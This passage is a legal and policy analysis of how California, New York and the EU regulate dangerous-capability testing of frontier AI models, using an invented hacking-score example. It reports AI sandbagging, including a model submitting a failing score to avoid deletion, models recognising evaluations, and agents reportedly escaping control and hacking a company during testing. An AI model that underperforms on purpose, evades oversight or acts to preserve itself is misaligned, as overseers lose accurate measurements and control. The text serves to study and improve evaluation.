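Employees may be the best source of evidence about weak testing, since they know whether the team ran out of time or never tried the scaffold it had promised. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation of the act to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Poor elicitation alone does not violate SB 53, so an evaluator who thinks only that a test was done badly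 has a weaker case unless the developer had committed to better testing in its framework. The evaluator could still report it if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

### The cost of a breach and the incentive to promise less

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general could try to treat each model, test or misleading statement as a separate one. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid false statements, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

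Developers have a legal reason to make few specific commitments, since they can be penalized for breaking one but do not have to make any. Suppose a framework contains 20 specific testing commitments, and the company has an independent 5% chance of missing each one on a given release. It would have a 64% chance of missing at least one. With two commitments, the chance would be about 10%, so the company would face less legal risk even if it ran the same tests.

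Some evidence fits this incentive. OpenAI left most of its effort clause out of the document it wrote for regulators, and xAI dropped its fixed limits from the June 2026 version of its framework. But both companies may have had other reasons, and Meta did the opposite in April, when it added scaffolds and token budgets. The fines are small enough that a company might worry more about its reputation, or about how its documents would look in another lawsuit. Signatories of the EU Code have already promised state-of-the-art elicitation, so even with a less detailed Californian framework, they would still have to meet that standard for models they offer in Europe.

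### New York's first text named what testers had to consider

An early version of New York's bill, S. 6953-A, would have required much more. It called for a "safety and security protocol" that described the testing procedure in detail. The developer would have had to describe how its tests assessed whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, run it "with increased computational resources" or combine it with other software in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. The developer would also have had to consider whether the model could escape control or help create another frontier model.

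In that passage, the bill named the main means of elicitation, though it did not use the word "elicit". Modifying a model includes fine-tuning, added computing power could mean longer runs or more attempts, and other software includes scaffolds and tools. A company that tested its model only as a plain chatbot would have struggled to describe how its procedure covered all of these. But the bill did not set an amount for any of them, so a short fine-tuning run might have been enough.

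The early print would also have made weak testing easier to expose, by requiring developers to write their requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developers had followed them. A promise of "significant effort" would probably fail that test, while a promise to fine-tune on a named dataset and give the model 30 attempts per task would pass.

Developers also had to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". No one can replicate a hacking test without knowing the prompts, tools, number of attempts and token budget, so this duty would have covered most of what a reviewer needs. Developers had to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, but they had to make them only "as and when reasonably possible". The legislature passed a later version of the bill in June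 2025. That version kept the duty to record tests in enough detail to replicate them, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

Developers had to keep the records but did not have to publish them. The early print gave the attorney general access to the protocol on request but did not expressly do the same for the test records, so he might have needed a subpoena to get them. It would also have required a yearly independent audit and barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That ban would have given developers a practical reason to search hard for dangerous capabilities, since a weak test could have led them to release a prohibited model.

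### What survived in the final law

New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced the original text. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies much of SB 53 word for word, including the ten subjects and the exemption for deception in tests designed to elicit it. It drops the original's list of testing concerns, its duty to make replicable records and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

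New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. This difference could matter a great deal. "Handles" refers to what the developer actually does, and "in detail" gives the attorney general a reason to reject a framework that offers only general aims. A developer that wrote only "we conduct state-of-the-art evaluations" might satisfy California but would risk a penalty in New York for failing to publish a compliant document.

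A developer could comply fully with the New York wording by describing weak testing in detail. For example, it could run three benchmarks once each and list the prompts, scoring and settings. But readers would then see how little testing it had done, and it would have to run at least those tests. The wording helps mostly by making a framework specific enough to criticise and enforce.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, early print S. 6953-A | New York, final law |
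|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Never enacted in this form | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Description of testing | How the developer "approaches" thresholds | The testing procedure, "in detail" | "In detail", how it "handles" thresholds |
| Means of elicitation covered | None | Modification, added computing power, other software | None |
| Records of tests | No general duty | Detailed enough to replicate | No general duty |
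| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final law creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to implement the act. The office may adopt rules "as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. New York could use these powers to restore some of what it removed. The office could define "in detail" to require each framework to state the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools and any fine-tuning for its main tests. Those figures would bind developers, who must comply with their frameworks. The office could also require the same figures in the reports that accompany new models.

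The office's power to set a minimum, such as 50 attempts per task, is more doubtful. A power to require information does not obviously include a power to decide how companies test, and a developer could argue that a minimum goes beyond implementing a transparency law. The act sets no deadline for rules, so the framework duty will start even if the office has not explained what "in detail" means.

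Large developers will have to pay for the office's work through a shared charge. They must also file a statement with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The listed items cover owners, addresses and contacts, not testing, but the office may ask for more. The funding could help the office judge elicitation, which takes technical staff. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries, but SB 53 doesn't fund it through a comparable charge or give it a general power to add reporting rules for frameworks.

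In New York, as in California, only the attorney general can sue a company for failing to follow its framework. New York's law expressly rules out private lawsuits for violations. A researcher who thought a company had under-tested its model could complain publicly or to the authorities, but could not sue the company under the act.

### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

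OpenAI had classified the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. According to Nolan, the framework required special safeguards at that level to guard against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

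OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

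The dispute was about safeguards, but even on OpenAI's reading the outcome depended on a finding about the model's capabilities. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations (indirect tests) and that its experts had confirmed this. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

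Better elicitation could therefore have changed what the framework required. On OpenAI's reading, a test that missed the model's autonomy would have removed the need for the extra safeguards. SB 53 sets no direct standard for whether such a test is good enough, so the Midas Project would have had to look for one in OpenAI's own framework, where the effort clause states only an aim.

The dispute also exposed a problem with letting companies write the rules that bind them. A company knows what it meant by a clause, so it can later offer an interpretation that outsiders cannot disprove. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not tell them to treat a framework the same way. Doing so would give developers a reason to write clearly. If courts deferred to the company instead, vague wording would protect it by making a breach harder to prove and its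 statements about compliance look reasonable.

Developers could avoid much of this by settling unclear points before a release. If a developer first explains a clause in its safety report, nobody can object to the interpretation before the model is out. The explanation might also amount to an unacknowledged material modification if it narrows what the company had promised. For an effort clause, developers would state in advance which attacker the testers have in mind, which settings they will use, and what happens if they can't rule out a capability.

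OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. In his view, companies need only adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and follow it. The allegation remains unproven, and it did not lead to a ruling on what OpenAI's wording meant.

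### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different event, the July attack in which OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance rules but not SB 53, so the suit should not be counted as the first enforcement of SB 53.

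SB 53's definitions help explain the choice of law. Pho reported that the act did not cover the hack. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model deceiving its developer can also qualify without any injury, if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents did this and whether the exemption for tests applied. The agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, which is designed to bring out hacking ability and not necessarily deception, so the exemption might not have applied.

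Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring and misled the public about its safety practices, an accusation also reported in AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing only 27 incidents. The suit concerns containing models more than measuring them, but if a company can face a claim for misdescribing its monitoring, it could face a similar one for exaggerating how hard it had tested a model.

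The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Bonta named two OpenAI entities, so he would need to prove 200 violations by each to reach $1 million, the most he could get for a single violation of SB 53. Under the older law, he is also asking for the return of money, the surrender of profits and court orders to stop the alleged practices, whereas the framework provisions of SB 53 allow only a civil penalty. The Unfair Competition Law also prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so an attorney general might try to base a claim under it on a breach of SB 53.

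Getting evidence may be harder than finding a legal basis. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI may dispute this account, but if it is accurate, an investigator trying to find out how many attempts a model had in a test, or whether the testers removed its refusals, could face the same difficulty. New York's abandoned duty to keep replicable records would at least have ensured that the records existed.

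### Other states and federal pre-emption

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, as all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that operates in all three states could write one framework that satisfies the most demanding law. Californians might then get a more detailed framework because New York requires one. The developer could also publish separate documents and include the details only where the law requires them.

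Federal law could override these state requirements. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In October 2026, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* described a growing tension in US AI governance as California completed another round of legislation. A month later, Ziosi and colleagues still treated SB 53 as a law for California to implement and hoped its results would inform federal policy.

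Both states already allow federal rules to replace part of their own. If a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents is at least as strict, California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's new office can let developers follow it instead. Neither office can do this for the rules on frameworks, so a developer would still have to keep its promises about testing unless Congress, or a court applying federal law, removed that duty.

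## When would two wordings give different verdicts on the same model?

Two effort clauses give different verdicts on the same model when one would lead testers to count a score above the threshold and the other a score below it. The example below is invented.

A developer has a set of 100 hacking tasks. If its new model can solve half of them, the developer has to add safeguards before release. The testers get four scores:

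- 20% with plain prompts
- 35% with scaffolding that anyone can download
- 52% with the computing budget of a capable criminal group
- 70% after fine-tuning with methods that only the developer's own staff know

All four are honest measurements of the same model. The table applies five yardsticks from company policies and the EU Code.

| Yardstick | Score that counts | Verdict | What a judge would need to know |
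|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate scaffolding | Probably 35% | Probably below | What the scaffolding has to be appropriate for |
| A realistic attacker | 52% | Above, if the attacker is the criminal group | The attacker's money, skill and access to the model |
| Best available scaffolds | 35% | Below, unless a bigger budget or better private scaffolds count | Who must be able to get the scaffolds, and how long testers must run them |
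| State of the art (EU Code) | At least 52% | Above, if the developer's risk scenarios include the group | The scenarios, and whether secret methods count |
| Maximal capability | At least 70% | Above | Almost nothing, since one score over the threshold is enough |

### Where each yardstick places the model

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, "appropriate scaffolding", most testers would report 35%. The 20% result used no scaffolding, so it would be hard to defend unless people will use the model only as a chatbot. If "appropriate" means suited to the products customers will build, the criminals' budget is irrelevant and the model is below the threshold. But 52% is the better figure if the scaffolding has to suit the threat that the threshold is meant to address. Google DeepMind's 2026 wording, which adds inference compute, supports this second reading more strongly but doesn't require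 it.

The word "appropriate" can constrain a company more in a law than in a voluntary safety policy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from some systems without specifying the level. The Act relies mainly on technical standards to do that, and a company that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to comply. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company facing a claim for damages has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, according to the European Law Blog (2024). A voluntary safety policy comes with neither an outside standard nor a burden of proof, so the company decides what is appropriate.

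A clause about realistic attackers ties the testing effort to the risk. If a model is above the threshold under this clause, a realistic attacker could use the capability, and testers don't have to try methods that no attacker has. But the verdict is only as good as the assumptions about the attacker, and two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of two about how much money a criminal group has. Suppose the group's budget is 100 times what the testers spent to reach 35%, and each doubling adds the same number of points, roughly as AISI found on its own hacking tasks. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so each one adds about 2.6 points. With half the group's budget, the model would score 49.4% instead of 52% and fall below the threshold.

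They could also disagree about how skilled the group is, or whether it could steal the model's weights and fine-tune them. A lone amateur might never get past 35%, while a state intelligence agency might rediscover the developer's secret methods or steal them as well.

Taken alone, OpenAI's phrase "best presently-available scaffolds" points to 35%. The 70% score came from fine-tuning, which isn't scaffolding, and the phrase doesn't set a budget for running the scaffold. But in OpenAI's policy, the phrase is part of a longer clause about what the adversary in its threat model could extract. If that adversary is the criminal group, the right figure is 52%. A company that copied only the words about scaffolds could reach the opposite verdict.

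Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* quotes the definition of "available" in EU law on industrial pollution. A technique is available if the relevant industry could use it on economically and technically viable terms and the operator has reasonable access to it. An expensive commercial scaffold might well meet this definition, but an experimental one inside a rival's laboratory would not. The pollution rule is about what a factory operator can obtain, whereas in a test for dangerous capabilities it also matters what an attacker can obtain, which may include leaked tools that no honest company could buy.

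Under the EU Code, signatories must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. If the developer's scenarios include the criminal group, the model is above the threshold at 52%, whether or not the secret fine-tuning methods count as state of the art. If the scenarios include only an amateur, the verdict depends on whether those methods count.

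Under Amazon's wording, "maximal capability evaluations", there would be very little argument that the model is above the threshold. But if the best score had been 45%, the testers would have had no clear point at which to stop and report that the model was below it.

Safety law offers one possible stopping point. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes linking the Act's idea of the state of the art to the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would take far more money and effort than they are worth. For testing, this could mean continuing while more effort has a fair chance of changing the verdict and is in proportion to the harm. The developer in the example should then keep testing at a score of 35%, but could stop at 52% unless a higher score would affect its choice of safeguards.

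The wording would matter much less if the threshold were further away. At a threshold of 15%, the model would be above it even with plain prompts. At 90%, the model would probably be below it by every yardstick except the maximal one. An employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team described a real case of this kind in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic had stated that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The employee corrected this, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the thresholds were so far away that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation. That can be a good defence of an imperfect test, provided the company has some basis for estimating how much the results would rise with better elicitation.

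### How European law reads "state of the art"

The Code's definition of the state of the art dates from July 2025, but European courts and regulators have dealt with the phrase in other fields for decades. According to Schmitz, Germany's Constitutional Court placed the state of the art between two other standards in its 1978 Kalkar decision on atomic energy.

| German standard | What it requires | Closest score in the example |
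|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that have worked in practice and that most experts accept, even if better ones exist | 35% |
| State of the art | At least the best technique available, even if most experts have not yet adopted it | 52% |
| State of science and technology | The latest scientific knowledge, whether or not anyone can yet buy or use it | 70% |

The right-hand column only roughly applies the court's scale to the invented scores. Large token budgets fit the middle row because AISI has published results using them and anyone with the money can use them. According to Schmitz, a technique normally becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, so the developer's secret methods would belong in the bottom row.

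The Code may be stricter than the German middle standard because it defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant "research, governance, and technology". The word "research" suggests that this includes methods not yet on the market, so the secret methods could count.

Schmitz also argues that the standard is objective, so a company's own budget and skills don't lower it. Other words in a law, such as "proportionate", can allow for cost. The developer therefore couldn't defend the 35% test by saying that its evaluation team was small, but it could argue that the risk didn't justify a more expensive test.

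Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a producer could escape liability for a defect by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover it. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that this meant the most advanced knowledge, regardless of the usual practice in the industry or what the producer actually knew. But the knowledge had to be "accessible", a word that the court left national courts to interpret.

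That case was a dispute about whether two wordings would give different verdicts. The British law implementing the directive referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission argued that this made it too easy for producers to escape liability, because they could point to their industry's standard precautions. It said the directive required them to show that nobody could have found the defect.

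The court dismissed the case. It noted that the British law put the burden of proof on the producer and did not limit which knowledge counted, and that the Commission had not cited any judgment in which a British court read the law more leniently. Differently worded rules can therefore lead to the same result if the same kind of judge reads them with the same purpose in mind. Company policies have no common judge. Each company interprets its own clause first, and often nobody else rules on it.

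The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly covers software and keeps the defence. A recital in the Council of the EU's text (2024) refers to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible" and again rules out the company's actual knowledge as the test. Countries can still impose liability for some products where the defence would otherwise apply.

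It is unclear whether a dangerous capability would make a model defective. If it did, the developer in the example would have a poor defence, because its own staff had found the capability. It also couldn't rely on trade secrecy to keep the 70% result out of court. Once a claimant has shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

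Someone usually has to turn "state of the art" into a list of methods before an inspector can use it. In German IT security, the industry association TeleTrusT publishes such a list, which Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) describes as non-binding but widely used in audits, procurement and supervision. The European AI Office could come to rely on a similar guide to elicitation. But Schmitz warns that industry associations have an interest in getting approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. AI developers writing such a guide might well choose public scaffolding and modest budgets, and the model in the example would then pass at 35%.

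### When only one company knows the method

Suppose a second company builds an identical model but doesn't know the secret fine-tuning methods. Suppose also that both companies' risk scenarios involve only an amateur attacker, so matching the attacker gives 35%.

If "state of the art" includes any knowledge accessible to the company, the first developer has to count its 70% and the second can report 35%. Only the first model is then above the threshold, although both are equally dangerous. This reading also discourages companies from improving their elicitation, since they would have to count the results of any stronger method they found.

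The German reading treats both companies alike, because the secret methods have not reached the market. But it would let the first developer call its model incapable of something its own staff had seen it do. That is hard to reconcile with the Code's aim of measuring the capabilities that people can "likely" attain, since employees change jobs and other researchers may find the same method. The better reading is probably that a company must count what it has achieved but need not match secrets it has no way of learning. A clause calling for the "best known" methods would raise the same problem, because it wouldn't specify whether the public or only the company had to know them.

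The recitals of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly address the bad incentive by encouraging signatories to advance the state of the art and share evaluation methods with one another. If the first developer shared its fine-tuning methods, the second would have to take them into account, and both models would be above the threshold. But a method for getting more hacking ability out of a model would also help hackers, so the companies would need to share it privately.

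### The same test under California's law

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general would have to decide only whether the developer had kept to its own framework and described the risk honestly, not whether the model had reached the threshold.

Suppose the developer ran its official test with public scaffolding, got 35% and announced that the model was below the threshold. If the developer had promised "appropriate scaffolding" in its framework, the attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. If it had promised to match the effort of a well-funded criminal group, the attorney general could prove a breach from the test records. If it had promised maximal evaluations, the 70% result in its own files would be strong evidence of a breach.

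*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledges that the law holds developers to their own commitments but argues that transparency is not enough. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* gives SB 53 an average of 1.75 out of 5 against a set of AI principles and, on governance, similarly objects that the law only requires large developers to describe what they do. In the example, this criticism is fair to the vaguest clause but less fair to the attacker clause, which the state could enforce.

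The ban on misleading statements might matter more than the choice of yardstick. If the developer published the 35% score and left out the two higher ones, readers would probably take 35% as its best estimate. The developer could reply that the score was accurate for public scaffolding. This defence would be much stronger if it had told readers that the score came from public scaffolding alone and that other methods had produced higher ones.

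### The case for flexible wording, and the case against

Germany's federal IT security agency, the BSI, defends the phrase "state of the art" by arguing that technology develops faster than legislation. If a law had named the scaffolding behind the 35% score, developers could keep using it for years after better tools appeared. A "state of the art" requirement covers new tools as they appear, without lawmakers having to keep amending a list.

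Companies have a further argument, set out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy. The essay accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. But it argues that companies struggle to choose the right commitments years ahead, and that a bad commitment can divert safety staff from more useful work. People who think a requirement is unreasonable may also meet its letter and ignore its purpose.

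The essay describes how strict rules can distort testing. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow development. The author felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, but doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. The author expects that Anthropic will find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports with less at stake.

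This argument supports softer consequences but does little to support vaguer testing. A developer that must pause if its model scores 50% has a strong reason to decide that the test that produced 35% was appropriate, and a clause that named the criminal group would remove that choice. If a score of 52% no longer stops a launch, the company risks much less by promising to look for such a score. Anthropic softened the consequences and dropped the effort standard in the same rewrite, even though the first change had made the second less necessary.

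The essay's evidence from biology supports flexibility more strongly. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A single pass mark can't capture this uncertainty, so a company needs some freedom in what it concludes from its tests, though not necessarily the same freedom in how hard it tests.

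The author also concedes that a company with the flexibility to do the right thing can use it to do nothing, and proposes that outsiders compare the reports companies publish as a remedy. This works only if the reports describe the effort as well as the scores. If one company reported 35% with public scaffolding and another reported 52% with a criminal group's budget, a reader who saw only the scores would think the first model was safer, even if the two models were identical.

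In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's new policy and says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic admits that leaving the method open "creates a challenge", because one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would like third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, ideally through regulation and, in the nearer term, through independent auditors. Until every frontier developer has such reviewers, a flexible clause mostly leaves that judgment to the company that wrote it.

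Where outside judges do exist, vague wording can also hurt companies. *Scrutinising the interplay between data protection and cybersecurity* (2025), a law article, finds that the GDPR's open-ended security duty is in tension with the wide range of harm for which people can claim damages. It urges lawmakers to decide the trade-offs explicitly. An AI developer could have a similar problem under the EU Code if it stopped at 35% in good faith and the AI Office later decided that the state of the art required more.

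Defenders of flexibility mostly want freedom to choose methods, and a clause can grant that while still setting a fixed standard for testers to meet. In the example, the developer could let its testers pick any scaffold, tools and prompts, but require them to match a criminal group with a stated budget. It would have to revise the budget from time to time, but probably less often than a list of the best scaffolds.

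## Do the rules cover models that underperform on purpose?

A clause that names an attacker and a budget is useful only if the model isn't sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) during the test. If it is, a developer could match the attacker's resources exactly and still get a score that is far too low. The EU Code requires signatories to guard against sandbagging. OpenAI treats it as a subject for research, while Google DeepMind's elicitation clause and the main sections of Anthropic's policy contain no promise about it. California and New York don't require developers to look for it.

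### Why more effort may not help

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks but solves only 45% of them in tests, and the threshold is 60%. Allowing more attempts may not raise its score, because the model can fail the same tasks every time. This is the case where α is 0 in the formula that Wallace and colleagues used for correlated attempts. Since *k*^0 is 1 for any number of attempts *k*, the tester learns no more from fifty attempts than from one.

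Wei and colleagues advise testers to keep raising the number of attempts until the score stops rising. This could even make a sandbagging model's result look more reliable than it is, because the score might never rise and the tester would then take 45% as the model's limit.

Refusals are easier to deal with than sandbagging, because a tester can see them in the transcripts and switch to a helpful-only version of the model. Sandbagging looks like a real lack of ability, and training a model not to refuse doesn't necessarily stop it.

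Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Such a model may still do its best, but if it can tell tests from real use, it could underperform only in capability tests. Awareness is a more direct problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model would deceive a user, because the model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that this becomes harder to detect as models improve.

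### How often models suspect a test

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI found models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but had no evidence yet of models attempting this spontaneously.

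*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Something in the test presumably linked a good score to deletion, so this fits with AISI's finding if "spontaneously" means without a set-up that gives the model a reason to fail. But ordinary capability tests may also give models such a reason. Developers publish the policies under which a high score leads to restrictions, so a model could have learned about that link in training.

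Evaluation awareness is much better documented. IAPS cites AISI's test results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only the model's own remarks would have wrongly concluded that awareness had fallen.

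These figures don't show that the model underperformed. The 80% also needs to be compared with how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test, because a model that took every conversation for a test would identify 100% of evaluations without being able to tell the two apart. Models newer than Opus 4.6 may well recognise tests more often.

### Whether testers can recover hidden ability

Researchers test methods against sandbagging on models they have made to underperform, because they need to know the models' real ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard set-ups. In one, the prompt tells the model to do badly. In the other, called password locking, researchers train the model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. They can then measure how much of the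 gap between the model's honest and sandbagged scores a method closes.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested a new method on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Without retraining, the method shifts part of a model's internal activity towards the level seen when the model answers honestly. It closed 94% to 101% of the gap, matching fine-tuning. In the hacking example, that recovery would raise the score from 45% to about 69% or 70%, well past the threshold.

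Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right adjustment. An adjustment derived from school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge that the models had withheld, so testers may not need dangerous material to use the method. But prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) each produced sandbagging that needed a different adjustment. Testers who don't know what caused the sandbagging could therefore use an adjustment that doesn't work.

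Fine-tuning has a longer record. Le and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and others in which fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities but a simpler way of altering a model's internal activity failed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* says that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct answers, is the most widely adopted approach and needs only a small number of those answers.

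This is encouraging, but researchers built the sandbagging into these models, and the largest is probably much smaller than a frontier model. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might respond differently. Testers also need correct answers to train the model on, which are easier to supply for a multiple-choice biology test than for a task no human expert has managed.

Access is another limit. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its techniques require access to a model's weights, and that fine-tuning already works for anyone with that access. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts can use neither. Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms, because it can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knew.

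### What the EU Code requires

The second part of the elicitation clause in Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations", and gives sandbagging as the example. The glossary in the European Commission's text defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition includes behaviour in pursuit of goals that involve evading oversight, such as when a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms.

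This definition doesn't require proof of the model's intent. A consistent pattern of misleading results is enough, so the clause would arguably also cover a model that a rogue employee had secretly trained to fail. The word "systematically" excludes occasional mistakes.

An open refusal falls under the first part of the clause, on under-elicitation. It is not deception, because a tester who reads it forms no false belief. Awareness of being tested isn't deception by itself either, but the Code separately lists a model's ability to know whether it is being evaluated as a potential source of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it when they identify risks.

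The clause gives one set of examples for both parts, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes it the same way. Most of the examples, such as more computing power, higher rate limits and better tools, mainly help a model that is already doing its best. Fine-tuning has the strongest experimental support against sandbagging. A signatory that skipped fine-tuning would struggle to call its methods state of the art unless it had something at least as good.

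The glossary's entry on internal validity, the requirement that results be accurate and free from flaws in method, suggests more relevant techniques: reading transcripts in detail, using reasoning traces that reflect what the model is actually doing, and measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight. Under Appendix 3.4, testers should also have access to the model's internal activity where appropriate, which they would need for a method like Le and colleagues'.

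### What the companies promise

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines sandbagging more broadly than the Code defines deception. The definition covers any ability and tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions", whether or not anyone forms a false belief. OpenAI would find an elicitation approach that overcomes the sandbagging, or else use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

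The second option is useful because it doesn't require solving the problem. OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate the bound, but developers could estimate it from past models. Suppose a developer's last four models each scored 10 to 15 points lower on hacking than on ordinary programming. If a new model scores 80% on programming and 45% on hacking, the pattern suggests a hacking score of 65% to 70%. A cautious developer would use 70% as the bound unless it could explain the low score.

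However, OpenAI lists this only as a "potential response". Sandbagging is one of its Research Categories, and for these it commits to study the threat, improve measurement and share summaries where feasible. It doesn't commit to checking every model for sandbagging before release.

OpenAI's document for regulators addresses deliberate underperformance in its risk tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory. A model in the lowest tier "may subtly underperform when instructed". A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. The middle tier is hard to test for, because tests are less likely to catch a model that is better at evading detection. A clean result could mean that the model is in the lowest tier or well above it.

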